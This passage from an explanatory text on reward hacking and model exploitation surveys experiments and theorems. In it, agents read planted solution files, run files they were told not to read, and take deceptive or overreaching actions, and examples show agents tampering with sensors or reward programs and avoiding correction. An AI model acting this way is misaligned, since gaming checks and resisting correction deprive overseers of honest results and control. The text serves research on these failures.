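With fixed weights, an evaluation that covers almost nothing has little influence on the agent, which mostly pursues the goal it learned in training. In the model, this goal is assumed to be exactly the designer's, so the loss is close to zero. If a few checks carry all the weight, the loss is severe. Both cases satisfy the axioms. Wang and Huang have therefore shown that tools can reduce coverage, but whether more tools lead to more hacking also depends on how strongly the agent responds to the remaining checks.

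*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, builds on the paper but uses a different index, based on how well a set of test comparisons covers each quality. It multiplies the index by a factor that grows with the number of tools. According to the library's description, this factor is a heuristic, and no theorem supports its size. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, enough to raise a score of 0.2 to the maximum of 1.

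Wang and Huang present their last two claims as conjectures. So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, but it might also spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that this becomes worthwhile for the agent above some threshold of capability, and that beyond the threshold a more capable agent may leave its designer worse off. They reason that ordinary work brings diminishing returns while the gain from weakening the evaluation grows. They have not verified the condition needed to complete the proof.

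The theory predicts that if the same model is given more tools, the qualities that nobody evaluates will get worse. Researchers could test this, but existing experiments mostly cover the narrower question of what an agent does when a task leaves one unintended route open.

### What software agents do with an open route

Today's software agents can run programs, search files and use networks, so their designers rarely know every route to a passing score. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or appear to complete them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted far outside their assigned tasks, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

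Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured this tendency under controlled conditions. They started from Terminal Bench, a set of 89 tasks, such as recovering a password or repairing a database, that an agent carries out by typing commands. Automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. The researchers added a folder named "admin" to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by mistake. A monitoring program recorded every time the agent opened one of these files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether it had cheated.

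Five models attempted every task with each of five prompts, for 2,225 runs in all. One prompt was the original task with no warning. The others added an instruction, ranging from a vague request to avoid any "hacking vulnerability" to a ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warning of an information leak | Solution and test files forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
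|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should stay out, but its text, which the paper reprints, only explains what the files are for. The runs without a warning therefore test whether an agent infers an unwritten rule, like the person who walks around the vase. Some agents that broke the rule were open about it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the work without them. The monitor counts this as a hack, the same as when an agent copies the solution and doesn't disclose it.

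Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic case, because a designer can't describe an exploit she doesn't know about. The warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files, but they still did so in 12% to 25% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the warning than without it, although with one run per task the increase could be chance. In one of its runs, the model considered whether using the reference solution would count as an exploit and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving.

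More specific prompts worked much better, but the designer has to know what the agent might find in order to write them. She needed the same knowledge to check the cleaning robot's reward against each of its actions. The experiment only imitates an unknown exploit, since the researchers knew about the folder and left it out of the prompt. It can't show how well a vague warning works against a quite different trick. The monitor also can't detect an agent that fools the tests without touching the folder, so the true rate of hacking may be higher.

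A low rate for one kind of exploit is weak evidence about another, because rates vary widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also tested four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other reward hacking benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions. The four models did this in 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, they cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models.

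None of these agents was being trained on the tests it was given, so their behaviour reflects habits from earlier training rather than the best policy under the benchmark's reward. An agent trained on that reward could learn to use the folder more often. In the planted-folder experiment, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, and half of the first violations came in the first quarter of a run.

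Even a ban that names the right folder can fail to cover some ways of using its files. In one run with the instruction "Don't read the content of admin/", GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test programs, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

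## How simulator errors defeat a proof

An agent can find a strategy its designer missed using only its ordinary actions, if they have effects she didn't expect. The second premise, that the transition model is correct, then fails. This often happens in simulators. Engineers train robots in simulation because it is cheaper and faster than training them in the real world, so their agents face both the simulator's physics and the real world's.

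A proof about the real environment doesn't cover a simulator of it. For example, a designer can use conservation of energy to prove that a swimmer gets no more energy out of its stroke than its muscles put in. The proof is correct for real water, but it doesn't apply to a simulator whose code creates energy. An agent trained in that simulator may learn a stroke that fails in a real pool. This is model exploitation, which means doing well in a simulator or learned model through behaviour that does worse in the real environment.

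### Energy from nowhere

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. His program scored each creature, copied the best ones with random changes and repeated the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when he selected for swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

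The cause was how the simulator advanced time. A computer can't calculate motion continuously, so the simulator calculated it in small steps. Sims first used the Euler method, the simplest way to do this, which treats the velocity and force at the start of each step as constant until the step ends.

Sims's creatures had joints instead of springs, but a weight on a spring shows the error in its simplest form. Let the mass and the stiffness both be 1, so that the force is minus the position $x$ and the energy is $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12v^2$, where $v$ is the velocity. With a time step $h$, the Euler method gives

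$$x_{\text{new}}=x+hv,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v-hx .$$

Pull the weight out to 1, let go, and use a step of 0.1.

| Step | Position | Velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 0.51005 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.299 | 0.51515 |

In the first step, the spring gives the weight a velocity of −0.1, but the simulator updates its position using the old velocity of zero. The weight is now moving although the spring is stretched as far as before, so the total energy has risen by 0.005. Every step, including this one, multiplies the energy by 1.01. On a real spring without friction, the energy would stay at 0.5.

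In general, each step multiplies the energy by $1+(h\omega)^2$, where $\omega$ measures how fast the weight swings. With steps of $h=0.01$ seconds, a swing with $\omega=1$, which takes about six seconds, gains 10% in energy over ten seconds. A swing ten times as fast gains 1% on every step, so its energy grows about 21,000-fold in the same time. A designer who tested the simulator with ordinary movements would notice little error, but selection for speed would favour any creature that twitched.

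A small change to the code fixes most of the problem. If the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight, the energy in the table's example stays within about 5% of its starting value forever. But this method also fails once $h\omega$ exceeds 2, which means about 32 swings per second for a step of 0.01 seconds. A proof that relies on the corrected simulator must therefore also assume that nothing in it can oscillate faster than that.

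### Faulty collisions

Simulators also need rules for objects that touch. When Sims selected creatures for jumping, some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Cheney and colleagues ran into a mixture of both problems when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a corrective force. The robots used the energy this force added to vibrate across the floor. Because the accuracy of the physics depended on the robot's body, an error estimate from larger robots would have been wrong for these.

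*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One concerns a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues built in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which two teams of agents could move and lock boxes, ramps and walls. At first the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the area, the teams learned to play as the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked the entrances to rooms, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

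Then both teams found errors in the physics. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. The seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because an agent in MuJoCo could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, and so move the box it stood on.

Someone assuming ordinary physics could have proved that a walled shelter is safe once every ramp near it is locked in place. The proof would have included all the relevant actions, since box surfing uses only moving, climbing and holding, but it would have been wrong about their effects in the simulator.

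### Inputs nobody tested

Some formulas are accurate for ordinary inputs but fail for extreme ones. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary program to design a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. A good controller stops the aircraft with little stress on the cable and the pilot. The program quickly produced several controllers with nearly perfect scores. Each applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does, so extremely violent braking was scored as very gentle.

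Punch and a group of physicists had a similar experience when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best arrangement put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner whose cartwheels broke its simulator, is a similar case.

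Researchers can test a simulator on thousands of typical inputs and still miss the errors an optimiser exploits, because the optimiser favours the highest-scoring inputs, however rare. Even people with the complete code may not know what it does. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary program found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the original developers hadn't known about the bug after decades of play, although they had worked on a different version.

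### Borrowed players and learned games

A training environment often joins several programs, and an agent can exploit how they interact. In experiments with the war game StarCraft II, each agent controlled a unit in a small battle. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to move their units outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in computer player then took over and won for them.

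Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what happens next, with no hand-written physics. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside its predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent tends to visit situations unlike the network's training data, where the predictions are wrong. These errors are hard to repair because no single line of code contains them.

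Sometimes the simulator works correctly but the designer is wrong about what it allows. Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulated humanoid to find many ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that zero contact was impossible. The task usually ends when the robot's torso drops too low, but they removed that rule. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, its feet hardly ever touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues point out that the old rule had saved computing time but had also hidden this behaviour from researchers.

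### A circuit that became a radio

Training on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the designer may still leave things out of her own model. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The program controlled switches on a real circuit board and could connect transistors in any arrangement. Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which usually set the timing in such a circuit, to see what the program would use instead.

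Each circuit's score depended on how strong its signal was, how close the signal came to 25,000 cycles per second, and how steady it was during a 2-millisecond sample, long enough for 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The metal tracks on its board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating itself. Those waves were steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a high score.

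A proof about this circuit would have covered transistors, switches and wires. It would have shown correctly that these parts alone could not produce the signal, but the circuit would still have earned its score. Modelling the board more carefully would not have fixed the problem, because the signal came from other machines in the room. The circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

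### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

All simulators are wrong to some degree, and many are still useful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when the errors can mislead a designer about which of two policies is better. Let $T$ be the real transition model and $T'$ the simulator's. The two are *exploitable*, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

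$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

This is the definition of a hackable pair with transition models in place of reward functions. "Trivial" and "equivalent" mean the same for transition models as for reward functions.

Suppose a robot delivers a parcel by one of three routes and earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives. The simulator slightly overestimates the chance that the parcel arrives by the middle route and is accurate for the other two.

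| Policy | Real chance of success | Simulated chance |
|---|---|---|
| North route | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Middle route | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| South route | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| North 55% of the time, otherwise south | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The simulator ranks the three routes correctly. But the mixed policy in the last row scores higher than the middle route in reality and lower in the simulator, so the models are exploitable once the robot can randomise.

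The paper first considers all non-stationary policies, whose choices may depend on the time step as well as the state. On this set, any two transition models are exploitable unless one is trivial or they are equivalent. The proof reuses Skalse and colleagues' mixing argument for rewards, which still works because, under any transition model, the value of a mixture of policies is the average of their values.

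For ordinary policies, which depend only on the current state, the proof for rewards fails when the physics changes, because it applies both rewards to the same visit counts and those counts depend on the physics. The paper instead examines how each value changes when the policy changes slightly.

1. At any policy that gives every action some probability, each transition model has a direction of steepest improvement, meaning the small change in action probabilities that raises the value fastest.
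2. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. In the parcel example, the robot could take the middle route 10 percentage points less often, the north route 5.5 points more and the south route 4.5 points more. The real chance of success would rise by 0.001, and the simulated chance would fall by 0.004. The policies before and after such a change show that the models are exploitable.
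3. If the directions agree throughout some small region, they agree everywhere. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and what holds for such functions in a small region extends to the whole set. The two models then rank all policies in the same order.

On any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless one is trivial or they are equivalent. The same proof gives the theorem on hackable rewards. Both results also cover the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

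### Why a short list of policies may not help

For nearly every finite list of policies, a designer can safely simplify the true reward by gradually changing it towards its negative and stopping when policies that had different values first tie. This method doesn't work for transition models because probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a transition model has no negative. A policy's value also doesn't change in proportion to the probabilities.

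The paper gives a counterexample with two states. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The three listed policies choose the rewarded action in both states, in one state, or in neither. The first policy is best and the last is worst wherever the actions lead, so the ranking is the same under every transition model. No safe model therefore gives a different ranking from the true one.

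This failure is harmless, since no simulator could mislead anyone about these three policies. It shows only that the theorem for rewards has no general counterpart for physics. A designer with a short list of policies still has to check whether her simulator reverses the order of any two policies on it, and the paper leaves open which conditions would prevent this. Potential-based shaping can't help her, because it preserves the ranking of policies under any transition model, and so preserves the simulator's ranking, including its mistakes.

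### The safe horizon

Some reversals are too small to matter. If the delivery robot may use only policies that succeed at least 89% of the time, the simulator can still misrank two of them, but they might differ by only 0.0005. The paper therefore calls two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ under one model and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ under the other.

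Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count, and also the highest possible value of a policy. The safe-horizon theorem states that no set of policies makes the models $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as

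$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\;\le\;H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a simulator with an error of at most 1% and a designer who tolerates reversals of up to 1, this gives

$$H(1,\,0.01)=\frac{2+\sqrt{400}}{2}=11,$$

so the discount factor can be at most $10/11$, or about 0.909.

The proof relies on the simulation lemma, which limits how much an error in the physics can change the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr proved its tightest form in 2024. If $h$ is the effective horizon, then for every policy

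$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)|\;\le\;B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

In a reversal, one policy leads in one model and the other policy leads in the other. The two leads add up to at most $2B$, because each policy's value changes by at most $B$ between the models. If both leads were larger than $\varepsilon$, they would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible when $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. For $h=11$ and $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is exactly 1.

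A simple case reaches this limit. A robot earns 1 on every step until it breaks down. One button is safe and the other breaks the robot 1% of the time, but the simulator swaps them. With a horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the wrong button scores 1 higher in the simulator.

Simulator errors matter much more when the agent plans further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and an error of 1% can change a policy's value by almost 50. To ensure that errors can't reverse the ranking of two policies whose values differ by 1 or more, the designer would need to reduce the error to about 0.01%.

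The lemma also implies that a proof in the simulator can hold in the real world. If the intended policy leads every alternative by more than $2B$ in the simulator, it also leads in reality, because the simulator can overestimate the intended policy by at most $B$ and underestimate an alternative by at most $B$. With a horizon of 11 and an error of 1%, a lead of more than 2 is enough.

The errors in the earlier examples weren't small in this sense, because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere. If a ramp goes through a wall from one particular position, the error there is 1, so $\delta$ is 1 however accurate the rest of the simulator is. The safe horizon then falls to $1+\varepsilon$, which for $\varepsilon=1$ means a discount factor of at most 0.5. The weight on the spring has the same problem. After the first step it should be at 0.995, but the simulator puts it at 1. This also counts as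 an error of 1, because the measure doesn't account for how close a wrong outcome is to the right one. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states, and the paper leaves continuous motion to future work.

The limit can also be far too cautious. In two small examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allowed for reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. To use the theorem, a designer also has to know $\delta$. Tests can estimate the error only for the states and actions she tries, and the agent may do well through ones she hasn't tried.

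### Can anyone verify a model of the world?

Some researchers still hope to base safety on proofs about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

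The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, like the one for Doom, is near the bottom. Models that experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Dalrymple and colleagues let a model allow more than really happens, so it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. For a person, the model could contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to check every one. The proof then holds for anyone whose real behaviour is in the set, even if the model can't predict what they will do. This is dominance over a class of environments again, and it is the strongest technical answer to people who doubt that anyone can model the world. But a wide enough set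 may leave nothing useful to prove. If the model lets people do anything, no proof can show that a moving robot will never collide with one, because someone could run into it.

A safety proof can allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each of $n$ steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An error rate of 0.1% gives a bound of about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The error rate must also hold for the steps that the agent actually takes. For the agent in the simulated Doom, an error rate measured in ordinary play would have been much too low.

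One objection is that the world is too complex to model. The paper replies that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every route to harm. Humans might also be unable to check the AI's model, and the paper accepts that accuracy may trade off against interpretability.

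They also reply, more convincingly, that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build such models, though it doesn't show that anyone can make one accurate enough for a strong guarantee. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time working out specific threats.

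### Mars landers, viruses and databases

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs of how physical systems will behave in the world would be so valuable that examples should exist if they were remotely practical. Dickson knows of none. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that certain kinds of bugs would not cause its onboard software to fail. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

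Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are the hardest to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need to start from detailed measurements of the body that nobody can make.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal had been much narrower. It included DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine can check for those without simulating anyone's body. The commenter is right about the proposal, but the narrower proof depends on a list of harmful sequences and doesn't protect anyone from one that isn't listed.

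Omohundro, who with Tegmark had proposed building AI on provably safe systems, replied to Dickson on the forum LessWrong that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. Omohundro added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, since engineers can design theirs to be easy to verify. This also answers part of a more theoretical objection by Young, who argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. A limit on verifying systems in general may not apply to one designed for verification.

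In the most telling reply, another commenter pointed out that a programmer can prove that her program does what she intends, and even that it resists attack. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, she would need a model of every system the program might contact, bugs included. The owner of the cleaning robot had the same difficulty with things in her house that she didn't know the robot could reach. Biology would be much harder to model than software, whose behaviour is exact and repeatable.

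Omohundro then described a more limited aim, which was to protect infrastructure, such as computer hardware and cryptographic keys, from attacks by AI, rather than to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely. A commenter agreed that this was useful but noted that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. The two sides now nearly agreed on what formal proofs can do for software and for machines designed around them, but they still disagreed about proofs that cover everything an AI system might affect.

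### A programme turns to software

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to use AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical settings such as supply chains and energy grids. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of course, and the programme later cancelled its planned second call for projects that combine software with physical processes. In May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* that starts with cybersecurity and moves on to power systems, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

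The change of plan doesn't settle the dispute, because the reasons the programme's leaders give for it don't concern the difficulty of modelling the physical world. AI improved faster than they had expected, which, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann also thinks that an international agreement to use AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. Critics might still see the change as a concession, because the programme now begins with cases where the thing to model is a computer.

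The new plan responds to part of the critics' argument. Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is developing tools to look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and others to compare the model with what happens while the system runs.

There is good evidence that the approach can work for software. In an earlier American programme, a formally verified operating-system core called seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a proof about software depends on the chip that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, much as Bird and Layzell's program used the metal tracks on its circuit board.

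## When the agent can influence the measurement

A designer with a complete list of actions and an accurate transition model can still reward the wrong behaviour if the reward depends on a reading that the agent can change. The cleaning robot's repaired reward was 1 for every step that ended with the room clean. A real robot needs a sensor to detect this, so suppose it receives 1 for every step on which the sensor reads "clean". Cleaning uses energy and carries a penalty of 0.2. Waiting has no penalty, and neither does a new action, covering the sensor with a cloth, which makes it read "clean" from then on.

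The discount factor is still 0.9. Starting from a dirty room, a robot earns $10-0.2=9.8$ if it cleans once and then waits, and 10 if it covers the sensor and then waits, so the best policy under this reward leaves the room dirty.

### Why a better formula doesn't help

Both robots produce the same readings, "dirty" at the start and "clean" on every later step. Any reward computed from the readings alone, however complicated, therefore gives both robots the same amount, and the robot that cleans ends up 0.2 behind because of the penalty for cleaning. Multiplying that reward by 100 changes the totals to 999.8 and 1,000 but leaves the gap at 0.2.

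To separate them, the reward has to depend on something else. A penalty of more than 0.2 for covering the sensor would work, but the designer would have to know about the cloth and detect its use. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward based on the full record of actions and observations can always solve the problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The designer rewards the agent only while the record matches that policy. But if she can write the policy down, programming the robot with it directly is usually easier.

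Limiting how much reward the agent can get doesn't remove the problem either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents learned to relieve a simulated need by manipulating a reward signal with a capped total. In both tasks, they ended their episodes without solving the task, although solving it was optimal. A modest penalty for resetting the signal restored the intended behaviour.

### What an agent can learn from false rewards

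Perhaps a cleverer agent could work out which rewards are false and ignore them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this with a *corrupt-reward MDP*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in each state into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

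In one example from "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and standing in the shower is worthless, then $C_{\text{shower}}(0)=1$, meaning that the robot observes a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0.

A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy would. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst agent's worst-case regret. The proof compares two worlds over $t$ steps.

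1. Take any world and replace each true reward $r$ with $1-r$. Change the corruption function so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The shower is now truly good.
2. The agent can't distinguish the worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true total is $G$ in the original world, it is $t-G$ in the reversed one.
3. Let $M$ and $m$ be the best and worst possible totals in the original world. The agent's regret there is $M-G$. In the reversed world the best total is $t-m$, so the regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, and one of them must be at least half of that.

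If the best total over 100 steps is 100 and the worst is 0, every agent falls at least 50 short of the best in one of the two worlds.

Limiting the corruption isn't always enough. Suppose an agent knows that at most two of ten risky states are corrupt, and it can reach any state and stay there. In some such environments, it still loses 0.9 per step in the long run, even if it aims for true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. The agent can't tell which rewards are false, even after seeing the reward in every state.

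An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. It can help if the robot also gets reports about the shower while in other places, for instance from a supervisor. If at most $q$ places corrupt the reports, a majority vote over reports from more than $2q$ places gives the correct reward. With one corrupt place, reports from three places are enough. A report from a single place that the designer knows to be safe is also enough. But if the supervisor is wrong about the shower wherever the robot asks, the vote gives the wrong answer.

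### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent may also be able to rewrite the program that computes its reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models can alter files that define a reward function, although those files were not used to train the models.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues analyses a remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, current-reward-function optimisation. Write $\Theta_t$ for the reward program installed at time $t$ and $R(S_t;\Theta)$ for the reward that a program $\Theta$ gives to the state $S_t$. At time $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

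$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current-reward: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Suppose the robot could install a reward program that always outputs 100. An ordinary agent would get more reward by installing it. A current-reward agent predicts that the room would then stay dirty and scores that future with the current program, which gives no reward for a dirty room.

Changing the reward program also changes what the agent will do later, and an agent can either plan for this or ignore it. In one example, the user wants diamonds, but the installed program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the program if the agent walks past. The agent can also reach the settings and change them itself.

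| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings so that both count, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward, plans for changes to its program | Avoids the user and the settings, then collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignores such changes | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that plans for changes to its reward program therefore protects the program even when it is wrong. An agent that ignores such changes accepts correction but doesn't protect the program from accidents.

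The proofs use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If a missing arrow breaks every such chain, this proves that the agent has no reason to influence that thing.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward program has no reason to influence the program if two conditions hold. The program must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward for a future state must not depend on which program is installed by then. If the agent plans for changes, the program must also contain no information about how the world works, and then the agent's only reason to influence the program is to preserve it. These conditions can fail. For instance, if other people can read the program, an agent might change it to convince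 them that the agent will cooperate.

None of this stops the robot from covering its sensor. It can leave the program alone and feed it false readings, which today's program still scores at a total of 10. Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal to address this problem by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. A robot that knows it has put a cloth over the sensor also knows that the room is still dirty, so it expects no reward for leaving the room dirty.

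Since the reward now depends on the robot's own model of the world, the robot might distort the model instead. It has no reason to distort it if the reward program is fixed, the model affects the world only through the robot's actions, and the robot plans as if it will always keep its current model. The designer's program must also interpret the robot's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs must keep track of the dirt. Training a model to predict observations rewards tracking the dirt only if some later observation could reveal it, for instance after someone removes the cloth.

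In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report that an ordinary agent quickly learned to tamper in a small rocks-and-diamonds world, while a current-reward agent did not. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) applied the idea to standard learning algorithms. When their agent receives a surprising reward, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

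If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. For example, with $\varepsilon=1$, a copy with a true return of 10 scores at least 9 and a copy with a true return of 7 scores at most 8, so the agent always ranks the better copy higher. This guarantee covers one experience at a time, so losses of up to $2\varepsilon$ each could still add up.

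In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the agents needed initial data without any hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected it in versions with the exploit removed, which required them to know what the exploit was. For the task in which a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, they also gave the agent a transition model without this illusion. The robot tasks needed less preparation because random behaviour was unlikely to trigger the exploit.

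### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a training method that leaves the agent able to tamper but aims to keep it from learning to. A supervisor scores single actions by how good their overall consequences would be, and the agent tries to maximise approval for its current action only. On each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

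Suppose the robot in the dirty room cleans half the time and covers the sensor half the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for covering, but covering also adds 5 to the score received on that step.

| Action the robot asks about | Average score if it asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks independently |
|---|---|---|
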